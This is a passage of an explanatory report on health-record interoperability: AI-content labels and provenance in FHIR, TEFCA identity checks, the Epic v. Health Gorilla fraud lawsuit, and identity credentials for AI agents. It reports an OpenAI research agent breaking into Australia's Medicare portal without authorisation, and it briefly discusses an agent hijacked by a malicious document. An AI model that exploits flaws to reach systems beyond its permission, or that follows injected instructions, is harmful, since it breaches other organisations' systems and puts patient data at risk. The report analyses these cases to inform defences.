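A signature can also fail when nobody has tampered with the file. It is computed from a hash that depends on every character, including spaces. A FHIR program treats `{"code":"AIAST"}` and `{"code": "AIAST"}` as identical, but a signature made on the first does not match the second because of the added space. Record systems routinely introduce such changes. Many store a resource's contents in a database and write a new file for each request, perhaps with the fields in a different order or a new identifier at the top.

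The usual remedy is a canonical form, an agreed layout into which both sides convert the resource before computing the hash. FHIR defines several. One omits the entire `meta` block, because servers routinely update the dates and tags there and each update would otherwise break the signature. The AIAST label is also in that block. If a clinic signs in this form, its signature stays valid as the resource passes between servers, but anyone along the way can delete the label without causing the Ohio hospital's check to fail.

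A canonical form does not help when a program changes the content itself, for example by dropping a field it does not support or converting the record to another format. The hospital can then check the signature only if someone kept and sent the original file.

### How labels get lost

Conversion can remove the label as well as the signature. Suppose Portsmouth sends the chart to a clinic that accepts only PDFs. The PDF reads "Allergies: penicillin (hives)". The label was in a separate field, so it disappears unless the converter's programmer chose to print it.

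The clinic might then use AI to turn the PDF back into FHIR, and under HL7's guide the new entry would get an AIAST label. This label would look like the lost one but refer to the AI's reading of the PDF. An allergy that a nurse had typed by hand would get the same label if it went through the same process. Provenance could distinguish the new label from the lost one by listing the PDF as a source, but it could not show who had written the words in the PDF.

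Hospitals also exchange data in HL7's older formats, v2 messages and CDA documents. In the blog post *Healthcare AI* (2024), Moehrke noted that both have places for security tags and can therefore carry the AIAST code. The guide does not yet support either format and has no rules for moving a Provenance record into them, so a converter may keep the label but lose the name of the model.

Labels can also go missing within FHIR. A sender can pack one resource inside another, but FHIR does not allow the inner resource to have its own security label. Software that packs the allergy into a larger record therefore has to label the outer record, and the reader cannot tell from that label which part AI wrote.

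Data can also end up on a server without its Provenance record. In the method that HL7 describes as the most widely supported, a system first creates the allergy record, the Device and any supporting documents, and then creates the Provenance that links them. If the last step fails, the allergy record stays on the server without its history. HL7 recommends using a FHIR transaction, which saves either everything or nothing, where the server supports it.

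Copying and pasting text removes both the label and the Provenance, because neither is part of the wording. Watermarks, which are patterns in the wording itself, are one attempt to solve this.

Labels are also lost when information is spoken, as when the VA's scribe drafted a new entry from the doctor's words. Even if the VA followed the guide perfectly, the entry's Provenance would accurately list the scribe, the doctor and the recording of that visit, but it would not show that the allergy began as another model's error three steps earlier.

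This also weakens a safeguard that Moehrke suggested in 2024. An AI system that reads a chart could skip anything with an AIAST label, so that models do not build on each other's mistakes. The VA's scribe heard about the penicillin allergy from a doctor, so it could not have skipped that information.

### Disclosure rules and early users

A hospital can also learn about a model from the company that sells it. Since January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, such as what data is behind a tool and how they tested it for accuracy and fairness.

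On 29 December 2025, HHS published a proposal, HTI-5, that would remove the disclosure requirement. It would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026). HHS says it aims to give developers and hospitals more flexibility. The public could comment until 27 February 2026.

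Removing the requirement would matter less to the Ohio hospital than to Portsmouth, because the disclosures go to people who use the software. They describe a tool in general, and they are not attached to a note and do not identify the release that drafted it. The indirect effect could be larger, because a vendor that no longer has to collect these facts has less reason to write a model card that a Provenance record could link to. Another part of HTI-5 could help preserve labels. The department wants every certified system to exchange data through FHIR, and each exchange that stays in FHIR avoids a conversion that might drop the label.

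There is little evidence so far that the guide is in everyday use. According to CHAI (2026), developers tested it at an HL7 event in January 2026 and planned another test for September. Engineers from Microsoft and Red Hat took part in the August meeting, which shows that large companies are interested but not that their products follow the guide.

Sussdorff's system is in live use at two German practices with about ten doctors. It transcribes what the doctor says, removes identifying details before a language model sees the text, and proposes FHIR entries for the doctor to approve. He said adding the guide took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. His design shows a small "AI assisted" tag beside each field that AI has contributed to, which a doctor can click to see the Provenance.

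The work took a day, which suggests that the guide is not hard to follow, at least for a company that controls its whole product. But the military's scribe feeds a far larger record system, and its notes pass to other organisations whose software would also have to keep the label. Even Sussdorff's system had been recording only Provenance. During the meeting, after hearing Moehrke's argument for the AIAST label, he opened a ticket to add it.

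## How the national record network identifies a requester, and the Health Gorilla lawsuit

An AI label describes data that has already arrived. The Ohio hospital also has to decide what to send to a care-coordination program that has requested its emergency notes on the sailor. TEFCA has a common procedure for identifying such a requester.

### What the two departments joined

The Departments of Veterans Affairs and War went live through the Oracle Health Information Network on 5 November 2026, according to Pennic's *VA and Department of War Go-Live on Oracle Health Information Network* (2026). Oracle's network is a Qualified Health Information Network (QHIN), one of a small group of networks that connect directly to each other and pass on their members' requests. A clinic that joins one QHIN can reach the members of the others. It can also join indirectly, through a company that is already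 a member. According to ASTP's *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update* (2026), ASTP, the federal health technology office also known as ONC, makes the policy, and the non-profit Sequoia Project oversees the QHINs as the coordinating body.

Clinicians in both departments could already get some outside records through the Joint Health Information Exchange, which enrols patients automatically and withholds the records of anyone who opts out, according to the Military Health System's *The FEHRM Expands the Joint Health Information Exchange* (2023). TEFCA gives them many more partners. Earlier in 2026, the federal history *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* counted over 71,000 sites or organisations in eleven QHINs. By November there were more than 110,000 clinical sites, though the two counts may not use the same unit. Epic and Health Gorilla, the main opponents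 in the lawsuit, each run one of the eleven QHINs.

Some members, such as the Social Security Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, do not treat patients, so a hospital cannot assume that every request comes from a doctor. Pennic notes that both agencies joined before the two departments did.

Hospital staff also could not approve each release by hand. HHS announced in June that TEFCA had reached one billion records, up from 10 million less than a year earlier, an average of over 2.7 million a day. Software has to make most of these release decisions using whatever information the request contains.

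### One request from start to finish

Suppose the care-coordination program belongs to Example Care, an invented company that has joined TEFCA. The program follows The Sequoia Project's *Facilitated FHIR Implementation* (2026), a procedure that took effect on 8 March and covers requests that use FHIR. TEFCA has a separate method for exchanging whole documents.

The program starts without knowing where the sailor has records. It sends the sailor's name, date of birth and other details to Example Care's QHIN, which returns codes for the organisations that have a matching patient. The program looks up the codes in a directory to find each organisation's FHIR server, and chooses the Ohio hospital. It then reads two files on the hospital's server, one describing what the server can do and the other explaining how to register.

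To register, Example Care's system sends the hospital a request signed with its private key. It attaches its own certificate, which the hospital uses to check the signature, and the issuing authority's certificate, which the hospital uses to check Example Care's. Every system has to support RS256, a full-strength version of the RSA method in the morphine example. If the checks succeed, the hospital returns a client identifier, which works like an account number for Example Care's software at that hospital.

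Each registration covers one purpose. A company that wants records for both treatment and payment must register two client applications, so that the hospital can apply different access rules to each. The purpose must also appear in the certificate, inside a web address that identifies the client. If the hospital replaces a client identifier, it must disable the old one but keep a record of it, so that an investigator can match old log entries to the right organisation.

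Example Care next asks for an access token, a temporary pass to the hospital's data. It sends another signed statement, part of which describes the requester. The fragment below is shortened and its values are invented. A real request would use an official code for its purpose.

```json
{
  "extensions": {
    "hl7-b2b": {
      "organization_id": "Organization/1.2.3",
      "organization_name": "Example Care",
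      "subject_id": "user-4471",
      "purpose_of_use": ["treatment"]
    }
  }
}
```

The hospital's server reads this, decides what to allow and issues the token. It may grant less than the program requested. Sequoia recommends that a token last no longer than 60 minutes, which limits how long a stolen one can be used.

With the token, the program searches the hospital's server for the sailor, using the same personal details as before. The server may return up to 100 possible matches, or only one if a longer list could break privacy law. The program picks the sailor and requests the notes and prescriptions, and both sides log every transaction. The hospital has to share all the patient data it has in the standard format, as far as the law allows, so in practice its main decision is whether to issue the token.

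In a variant of the procedure, the program can send data to the hospital at the last step instead of reading data from it. The hospital therefore relies on the same identity checks for notes it receives and notes it releases.

### Whether a request can name an AI

| Item | What it identifies | Could it identify an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The requesting system and its purpose | No, only the organisation's system |
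| Client identifier | A registered application | An agent, if the organisation registers it separately |
| `organization_id` | The organisation's directory entry, at the most specific level | No |
| `organization_name` | The organisation's name in plain words | No |
| `subject_id` | The requester responsible for starting the query | Possibly an agent, but nothing marks it as one |
| `purpose_of_use` | One approved purpose | No |

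`subject_id` is the hardest of these to interpret. Sequoia requires it "when applicable" and describes the requester as the one "responsible for originating the Query". If a nurse sends the query, the identifier should be the nurse's. If an AI agent requests the sailor's prescriptions on its own, one company might enter the identifier of the nurse who set up the agent, another might enter a code for the agent, and a third might leave the field blank. The procedure does not specify which is right. The Ohio hospital would receive either no identifier or one that might not belong to a person.

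The client identifier is more promising because Sequoia requires separate registrations for separate purposes, and a company could go further and register its AI agent apart from the software its nurses use. The hospital could then tell the two apart in its logs, as long as it knew what each registration was for. But Example Care has no duty to do this, and the registration would stay the same if the company moved the agent to a different model. Sequoia's table has no field for a model's version, a hash of its weights or its system prompt.

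For an ordinary request, the hospital doesn't seem to need to know whether a nurse or a program made it. Example Care is answerable either way, and a hospital has never asked which brand of software a clinic uses. The distinction matters more if a malicious document hijacks the agent and it starts collecting charts. Its requests would have a valid certificate, a registered client and a genuine company name. A hospital that noticed the problem could disable the client identifier, but that would also stop the nurses' requests if their software shared it. Separate credentials for agents would avoid this.

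The procedure requires much stronger evidence when patients ask for their own records. An app acting for the sailor must include a signed token from an outside identity service and personal details that the hospital can check against its own records. A company that says it is treating the sailor doesn't have to provide equivalent evidence, from the sailor or anyone else, that the sailor is its patient.

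### The 2027 deadlines and the provenance rule

The registration and token steps follow an HL7 security standard called SSRAA, which TEFCA is phasing in. By 1 November 2026, four days before the two departments went live, every QHIN had to be able to support SSRAA and issue the certificates it requires. Any FHIR system that a QHIN adds to the live directory after 1 January 2027 must use it. During the first quarter of 2027, SSRAA becomes compulsory for all FHIR registration, authentication and authorisation.

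Until then, two organisations can agree on a way to register outside the network's automatic process. Organisations can also choose their own FHIR partners in the live system until 1 January, so a hospital may be on TEFCA and still not answer a FHIR request from another member. An advisory group monitors progress and can recommend new dates, which ONC and Sequoia must approve.

Sequoia also requires every organisation that uses FHIR on the network to make a basic Provenance record available, so that others can see when a system converted data to or from FHIR. HL7's guide to AI transparency, by contrast, leaves such records optional.

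But the rule does not mention AI. Portsmouth could comply by recording which organisation created the penicillin entry and when, without disclosing that a model drafted it. The Ohio hospital would also have to request that record, since Sequoia requires only that it be available for query.

### What Epic and the hospitals allege

On 13 January 2026, Epic and four health care organisations (OCHIN, Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health) sued Health Gorilla in a federal court in California. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists 15 other companies and people as defendants, plus 100 "Does", the legal placeholder for people the plaintiffs cannot yet name.

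The case concerns two frameworks, Carequality and TEFCA. Private organisations created Carequality, and Congress provided for TEFCA in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Health Gorilla connects customers to both. Epic (2026) accuses it of enabling several customers to take and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records belonging to members of the "Epic community". The plaintiffs say these customers also took an unknown number of records from other organisations, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, but have not said how many veterans this affected.

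According to the complaint, the companies said they needed the records to treat patients, then marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. In *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the newsletter writer healthapiguy also identifies the false treatment purpose as the core of the alleged scheme. The plaintiffs say that some companies hid behind fictitious websites, shell companies and sham provider numbers, and that when one company was caught, the people behind it set up another.

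The plaintiffs also allege that some defendants put junk data into patients' records to appear to be providing care. If true, this is more dangerous for patients than selling their records, because a doctor may act on a false entry. It would also defeat the obvious check of whether a company that claims to treat people ever sends back clinical notes. This check will probably become less reliable, because a language model can write a convincing note about an appointment that never took place.

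The allegation against Health Gorilla itself depends partly on what it knew. According to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla connected these companies knowingly or "despite clear signs" that they wanted records for impermissible purposes. The claims include fraud, aiding and abetting fraud, breach of contract and violating the federal computer fraud law.

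### What GuardDog admitted

GuardDog Telehealth, one of the defendants, admitted that it had planned to provide remote monitoring and care for chronic illness, but that this "did not happen". Instead, throughout its existence, it requested medical records, summarised them and passed them to law firms. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it got the records through Carequality "by asserting a treatment purpose". Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records* reports that the practice goes back to 2022, when the company was called Critical Care Nurse Consulting.

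GuardDog and the plaintiffs filed an agreed judgment on 13 March. It permanently bars the company from requesting records through either framework and gives it a week to delete the records it has. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reported the ban later that month and noted that the claims against the other defendants continue.

The admission is strong evidence that a company can claim a false purpose for years before a court stops it. It is weaker evidence about TEFCA, because GuardDog said it got its records through Carequality. It does not show that Health Gorilla knew what GuardDog was doing.

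### Requests that nobody admits making

According to Healthcare Dive, GuardDog also said that a data broker called Unit 387 had used its identity, posing as Critical Care Nurse Consulting to request records without the company's knowledge. Unit 387 had joined Carequality through Health Gorilla, and the nursing company was one of its customers. GuardDog said it did not learn the full extent of these requests until 2025. This is one defendant's claim about another, and GuardDog has an obvious reason to shift blame.

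SelfRx, another customer of Unit 387, gave a similar account involving far more records. Someone used SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory to take more than 100,000 patient records, which may be about a third of the total in the complaint. In a sworn statement, the company's chief executive said that SelfRx had requested records for only 21 patients and added, "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records." Epic's *Abuse on the Interoperability Networks* includes both statements.

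Epic then dropped its claims against SelfRx (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). This suggests that Epic found the account plausible, although a plaintiff can also release a small defendant for other reasons, such as to get its evidence against a larger one. No court has established who took the records.

### Health Gorilla's defence

Health Gorilla rejects the accusations and asked the court in February to dismiss the case. It called the lawsuit "an attack on interoperability" and argued that the plaintiffs should have used the dispute process in the networks' contracts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. The National Law Review's *Interoperability Meets Litigation* (2026) treats the same issue, where contract enforcement ends and liability for fraud begins,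 as one of the case's main questions.

Health Gorilla also says that it cooperated, and that the lawsuit relies on facts it gave Epic during a months-long investigation of certain network members. It called it "telling" that none of the health care providers that joined its investigation are plaintiffs. Those providers may have been satisfied, or they may not have wanted to pay for a lawsuit.

Both frameworks' agreements allow a member to go straight to court for urgent orders against irreparable harm, which offers a reply to the argument about contracts. Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* reports that a commentator named Keeler noticed the language of this exception in the GuardDog judgment and suggested that Epic might rely on it against Health Gorilla too.

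Another defendant, LlamaLab, also filed a motion to dismiss. According to HealthLeaders, the company says that it helps injured people get records for their legal claims, and that the complaint lumps it together with unrelated companies. Its description of its work may be accurate, since patients can authorise a lawyer to collect their records. For a receiving system, the important question is whether a company doing that work told hospitals that it was treating the patient.

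The court scheduled a hearing on Health Gorilla's motion for 23 April. On 7 August, the federal panel that groups similar cases ordered related lawsuits to proceed together before one judge as MDL 3193. The panel treated what Health Gorilla knew as an open question, so the central allegation against the company remains unproven.

### What better credentials would have caught

GuardDog would probably have passed the identity checks in Sequoia's FHIR procedure. It was a real company with a real customer relationship, so a valid certificate in its name would have been accurate. The certificate, the registration and the token request would all have listed treatment as the purpose. A hospital's software can check that these three entries match, but all three come from the requester's side. A valid certificate shows that a known party is asking for the records, but it doesn't verify the party's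 reason for asking.

The SelfRx requests are different because the requester's identity is also in doubt, and stronger credentials could help with that. Under the new method, registering as SelfRx requires the private key that matches its certificate, not just a name in a directory. If no one else had SelfRx's key, an outsider could not have signed the requests.

But small companies often let an intermediary run the connection for them, and the intermediary may then hold the key. It could fill in any customer's name and sign the request correctly, and the hospital could not tell from the signature whether that customer had made the request. To prevent this, each organisation would have to control its own key, or at least get a regular list of the requests made in its name. For example, a company with 21 patients would have been alarmed by a monthly statement showing 100,000 records.

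An individual hospital would have found this much harder to notice. If the requests had gone evenly to 1,000 hospitals, each would have received about 100, which is not unusual for a company that really treats patients. Only someone with the combined figures, such as the QHIN, could have seen the total. Sequoia requires both sides of a FHIR transaction to keep a log, but the logs help only if someone adds up the entries and compares the total with the size of the requester's practice.

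AI agents would make these patterns harder to interpret. A sudden rise from 20 requests a day to 2,000 currently looks suspicious. A clinic might have a legitimate reason for the same rise if it had just installed an agent to prepare charts for every appointment, but nothing in its requests would show that it was using one.

### Vetting, oversight and their costs

The most direct remedy is to check companies before they join. A QHIN could confirm that a new member employs licensed clinicians, has a working clinic and bills for care. It would need to call or visit, because the sham provider numbers and fictitious websites that the plaintiffs allege would fool someone who checked only the paperwork. Even a visit has limits. GuardDog said it had meant to provide care, and an inspector in its first week might have found nothing wrong with the plan.

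There is also a conflict of interest, because the QHIN that brings in a customer can issue that customer's certificate. Hospitals across the country then rely on one network's vetting of a company it wanted to sign up.

A public directory would let outsiders check members too. It could list each member, the services it says it provides, and the QHIN and intermediary that connected it. Patients could then look up an unfamiliar name in their access history, and a hospital could see that three suspicious companies had joined through the same intermediary. A directory alone would have done little about the SelfRx requests, because SelfRx was a genuine entry.

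In June 2026, HHS announced closer supervision of TEFCA, including a new contract to verify that members follow its rules and extra reviews of the QHINs and their participants. HHS will refer possible fraud to investigators, including the Department of Justice. Olsen (2026), in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*, linked the contract to the rapid growth in the number of records exchanged. In its announcement, HHS did not mention the lawsuit or explain how reviewers would test whether a stated purpose is true. Reviewers could take a random sample of treatment requests and ask the company behind each one for proof of an appointment.

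Health Gorilla's chief executive, Bob Watson, has warned that bypassing the existing frameworks "risks destabilizing systems" on which hundreds of millions of patients and providers depend. He has an interest in the outcome, but the concern about delay is valid. Requiring the Ohio hospital to prove that the sailor was its patient before a military clinic released any records could delay treatment for the sailor's chest pain. Checking a sample afterward avoids that delay, but by then the clinic has already released the records.

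A network could also reserve the slowest checks for new members and those with unusual traffic, and approve requests from a long-established emergency department immediately. That would protect most urgent requests, but a small telehealth company would wait longer than a hospital chain and have fewer staff to answer questions, which could benefit large vendors. The judicial panel described Health Gorilla as "a competing implementer", and Epic both runs a QHIN and supplies record software to many of the hospitals that have to decide which requests to trust. The GuardDog admission shows that Epic's complaint has merit, but it does not justify letting one competitor decide which others are legitimate. An independent reviewer, such as the one HHS is paying for, is better suited to decide that.

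A hospital that is too cautious also runs a legal risk. In the same June announcement, HHS said it would refer both fraud and information blocking, the improper withholding of health records, to investigators. If the Ohio hospital doubts that Example Care is treating the sailor, it can refuse and risk a complaint, or release the notes and risk their being sold. It could call the sailor to ask, but it could not do that for every request.

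## Credentials for AI agents: the Medicare breach, the NIST project and Pentagon zero trust

A company that requests records through TEFCA has to identify itself, even if it lies about its purpose. Most public websites don't require visitors to identify themselves. In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a public website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September.

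### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine, using an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without an account or password.

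The agent read public and non-public files there and wrote to an internal server. OpenAI described the material as "aggregate health statistics and internal file names" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). In an email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the company also listed parts of program files and settings, and a small test file that the agent had created. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government had also found none when it announced the breach, but it was still investigating. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent might have reached three other government systems, two related to health and one to crime statistics.

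Neither side noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Australian Cyber Security Centre heard about it the same day, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

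OpenAI told Forlini that it had not notified the government earlier because it had not known about the breach. That explains the weeks before the August review, but not the 29 days between 12 August and the email. Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and conceded that it "should have handled our response better". It also promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

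Australia knows which company's agent broke in because that company reported it. Otherwise, Services Australia would have had to start from its server logs, and web server logs normally record a network address, not who runs the software at that address.

Albanese later called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". By then the government had accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), covers both the reporting duties of AI companies and how agencies pass on what they learn. A reporting duty would have shortened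 the wait after 12 August, but it could not have helped in the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

Better credentials would not have kept the agent out, because the portal was open to everyone and the agent exploited a flaw in it. The remedy was to fix the flaw. Credentials might have helped with attribution if the agent's requests had included something that identified OpenAI.

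### What a shared login hides

An agent inside a hospital usually has a login, but the login may belong to a physician who shared it. The record system checks only that the password matches the one on file, so the log shows the physician's name, and no one can later tell from that entry that an agent was involved.

The agent also gets all of the physician's permissions. If the physician can prescribe opioids, so can an agent that was only supposed to list the sailor's medicines.

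People share logins with AI agents without meaning to. NIST points to agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, which is convenient but has the same effect as handing over a password. Programmers often give an agent an API key instead, a long secret string that lets one program call another. The key does not identify the agent either, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and keys tend to end up in configuration files and logs that many people can read.

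Hospitals could require the physician to approve each step, which would formally make each approval the physician's own act. But NIST warns that people who face constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, as they already do when attackers flood a phone with login prompts. A log of approvals given this way is poor evidence that the physician agreed to any particular step.

### Workload identities, access tokens and signed requests

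SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is one way to give an agent the separate identity that NIST recommends. It covers workloads, meaning pieces of running software. SPIRE is a program that implements it.

Suppose Portsmouth runs an agent that prepares charts. When the agent's program starts, it has no password or key, so it requests an identity from a SPIRE service on the same machine. The service gets details of the calling program from the operating system and compares them with a list that an administrator has registered. The list might include the account the program runs under and a hash of the program's file. If the details match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate with a name such as `spiffe://portsmouth.example/chart-agent`. The certificate might last an hour, and the software renews it automatically, so nobody has to store a password that a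 thief could copy and use for years.

The certificate identifies the agent's program but not the language model it uses. Many agents are fairly small programs that send text to a model on another company's servers. If that company replaces the model, the file on Portsmouth's machine stays the same, so its hash still matches and the agent keeps its name. Verifying which model is running requires other evidence, such as signed statements from the hardware.

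An agent's identity alone also does not determine what it may see in MHS GENESIS. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, handles those permissions. It lets a person give one app access to data in another without sharing a password. The person logs in to an authorisation server and agrees to the access, and the server gives the app a signed access token, much like TEFCA's, that lists what the app may do.

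OAuth lets a server issue two kinds of token to an agent acting for a physician. One contains only the physician's name, so the system that receives it treats the agent as the physician. This is still impersonation, although the cryptography is better. The other contains both names and marks the agent as the one acting. A hospital that uses OAuth for its agents may therefore still be letting them impersonate physicians, depending on which token it uses.

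Signed web requests are meant for sites that have no prior relationship with the agent. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The operator's software uses the matching private key to sign part of each request, including the site's name and the time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then let the agent in, slow it down or refuse it, and its staff know whom to contact afterwards.

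If OpenAI's research agents had signed their requests, Services Australia could have searched its logs for OpenAI's signature. But a visitor can omit the signature, and a public statistics site cannot reject unsigned requests without turning away ordinary people. Because an agent could also omit it, the agent should not control the signing. An operator can route all of its agents' traffic through a gateway that signs every request, so that the requests identify the company even if an agent does something unexpected.

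### A physician, two agents and MHS GENESIS

Suppose a physician at Portsmouth wants to prescribe something for the sailor's knee and asks the chart agent which medicines the sailor already takes. The chart agent passes the question to a medication agent, which queries MHS GENESIS. This setup is invented, but it uses OAuth's existing method for exchanging one token for another.

The physician logs in with a smart card. Portsmouth's authorisation server checks that login and the chart agent's SPIFFE certificate, then issues a token. The tokens below are shown without signatures or expiry times, and the `patient` field was added for this example.

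```json
{
  "sub": "physician-88",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://portsmouth.example/chart-agent" },
  "aud": "medication-agent",
  "scope": "prescriptions.read allergies.read",
  "patient": "sailor"
}
```

Here the `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) identifies the software doing the work. The `aud` (audience) field identifies the only system that should accept the token, and `scope` lists what the token allows.

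The chart agent sends this token to the medication agent with its question. The medication agent checks that it is the intended audience and that the program on the other end of the connection really is the chart agent. It cannot use the same token at MHS GENESIS, because the audience is wrong. It takes the token back to the authorisation server, presents its own SPIFFE certificate, and gets a new one:

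```json
{
  "sub": "physician-88",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://portsmouth.example/medication-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://portsmouth.example/chart-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "mhs-genesis",
  "scope": "prescriptions.read",
  "patient": "sailor"
}
```

The medication agent is now the current actor, and the chart agent has moved one level down. The server has removed access to allergies because the question was only about medicines. MHS GENESIS checks the signature, expiry time, audience, scope and patient, then returns the prescriptions. It can log the physician and both agents.

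### Where the chain breaks

All of this depends on each program doing the exchange properly, and the shortcuts are easier to build. Nobody in the clinic would notice a shortcut, because the physician gets the same list of medicines in every row of this table.

| What the programmers did | What the MHS GENESIS log shows |
|---|---|
| Exchanged the token at each step | The physician, the medication agent and the chart agent |
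| Let the medication agent forward the first token, and MHS GENESIS skipped the audience check | The physician and the chart agent |
| Gave the medication agent a standing account of its own | The medication agent only |
| Gave both agents the physician's login | The physician only |

The standing account is probably the most tempting option, because a hospital only has to set it up once. It is also dangerous, because it has to cover every patient that any physician might ask about, so the medication agent could return the records of a patient the physician has no right to see. The log would not show the problem, and MHS GENESIS could not detect it, because the request does not identify the physician.

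OAuth has a weakness in how it treats even a correct chain. Under the token exchange standard, a receiving system bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. If Portsmouth finds a fault in the chart agent, MHS GENESIS can find the affected queries in its log afterwards, but it is not supposed to refuse a request because the chart agent appears earlier in the chain. Portsmouth would have to block the chart agent at the authorisation server.

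The chain can also end at the edge of an organisation. Some of the sailor's prescriptions may later be in a VA system, which would not by default recognise "physician-88" or accept tokens from Portsmouth's server. The two departments could agree on whose tokens to trust and how to match names. If they don't, a gateway between them might swap the token for a general account, and the VA's log would show only the gateway. TEFCA's token request has one `subject_id` and no obvious place for a chain.

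Token theft is a simpler problem. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, like a train ticket. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties the token to a private key. The agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

NIST also describes two proposals for making tokens more specific. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request access to something as narrow as one patient's prescriptions, instead of a broad category such as "medication records". Transaction Tokens would carry the details of the original task through each call, so that a second agent gets less authority than the first. The tokens in the example do both, but they are invented, and real tokens are often much broader.

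None of this proves that the physician knew about the query. The token shows that the authorisation server recorded a delegation to the chart agent. The chart agent then decided to involve the medication agent, which the physician may never have heard of.

### What NIST is planning

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project on these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes using products already on the market to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The project would produce a practice guide based on systems built in the centre's laboratories. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP relies on OAuth to decide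 what an agent may access.

Much of the paper consists of questions, some of which have no good answer yet. One is how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. This is manageable for the Portsmouth agents, since a request for a list of medicines is narrow. It is much harder for an agent told to find out why a patient keeps coming back to the emergency department, because that agent might need any part of the chart.

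An agent may have permission to see each of a thousand records, but the aggregate may be more sensitive than any single record, and the person who asked may not have permission to see it. The vaccination records of a whole base, for example, are more sensitive than one sailor's. A token that authorises each record separately does not prevent unauthorised access to the aggregate, so the hospital would need a rule about the combined records.

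Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. They left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase. This limit is a sensible starting point and fits Portsmouth's two agents well, but it excludes OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal and probably the care-coordination program that contacts the Ohio hospital from outside. The three suggested use cases are office work, security and software development, not health care.

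The paper also leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to a model to help it answer. A tool that only answers questions using a patient's chart may work this way, so the guide could fail to cover one of a hospital's most common uses of AI.

The public could comment on the paper from 5 February to 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November at a conference outside Washington, reports more than 600 formal responses. The talk was to cover what NIST had learned from the responses and how they had shaped the project, which the description still called "planned". The centre intends to release blog posts, an online collection of resources and formal NIST publications. The next post is to set out principles for designing agent identity. A hospital buying agents now will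 have to choose their credentials before the practice guide exists.

### Decentralised identifiers and other proposals

NIST's approach assumes that each organisation runs an identity system that others can learn to trust. Supporters of decentralised identifiers would rather not depend on that. A decentralised identifier is a name, such as `did:web:agents.example:chart-7`, that points to a small public document containing the holder's public keys. The agent proves it controls the name by signing with the matching private key. Other parties can then issue it signed credentials. Portsmouth might certify that the agent works for the hospital, and a testing laboratory might certify that it passed a safety evaluation.

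A receiving system can check these statements without belonging to the same network as the agent and, in many cases, without contacting the issuer. An agent could also keep its identifier when it moves to a new host. The document can include a hash of the model's weights, as in the proposal Otsuka and colleagues describe.

But anyone can create an identifier, and can easily create more if the first gets a bad reputation. The Ohio hospital would still have to decide whose credentials to trust. If it accepted only those from a few well-known bodies, it would again be relying on central authorities. It would also need a quick way to learn that an issuer had withdrawn a credential, as it would with ordinary certificates.

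Readers made some of the same arguments in comments under NIST's post on agent identity. A commenter from the company Hushmesh wrote that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including weaknesses in its staff and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, the receiving system has to trust all of them. The company wants a new design that would cryptographically link the agent, its authority, the people behind it and the data. A commenter from Atsign promoted a system in which each agent creates its own key on the machine it runs on and the data's owner checks every request.

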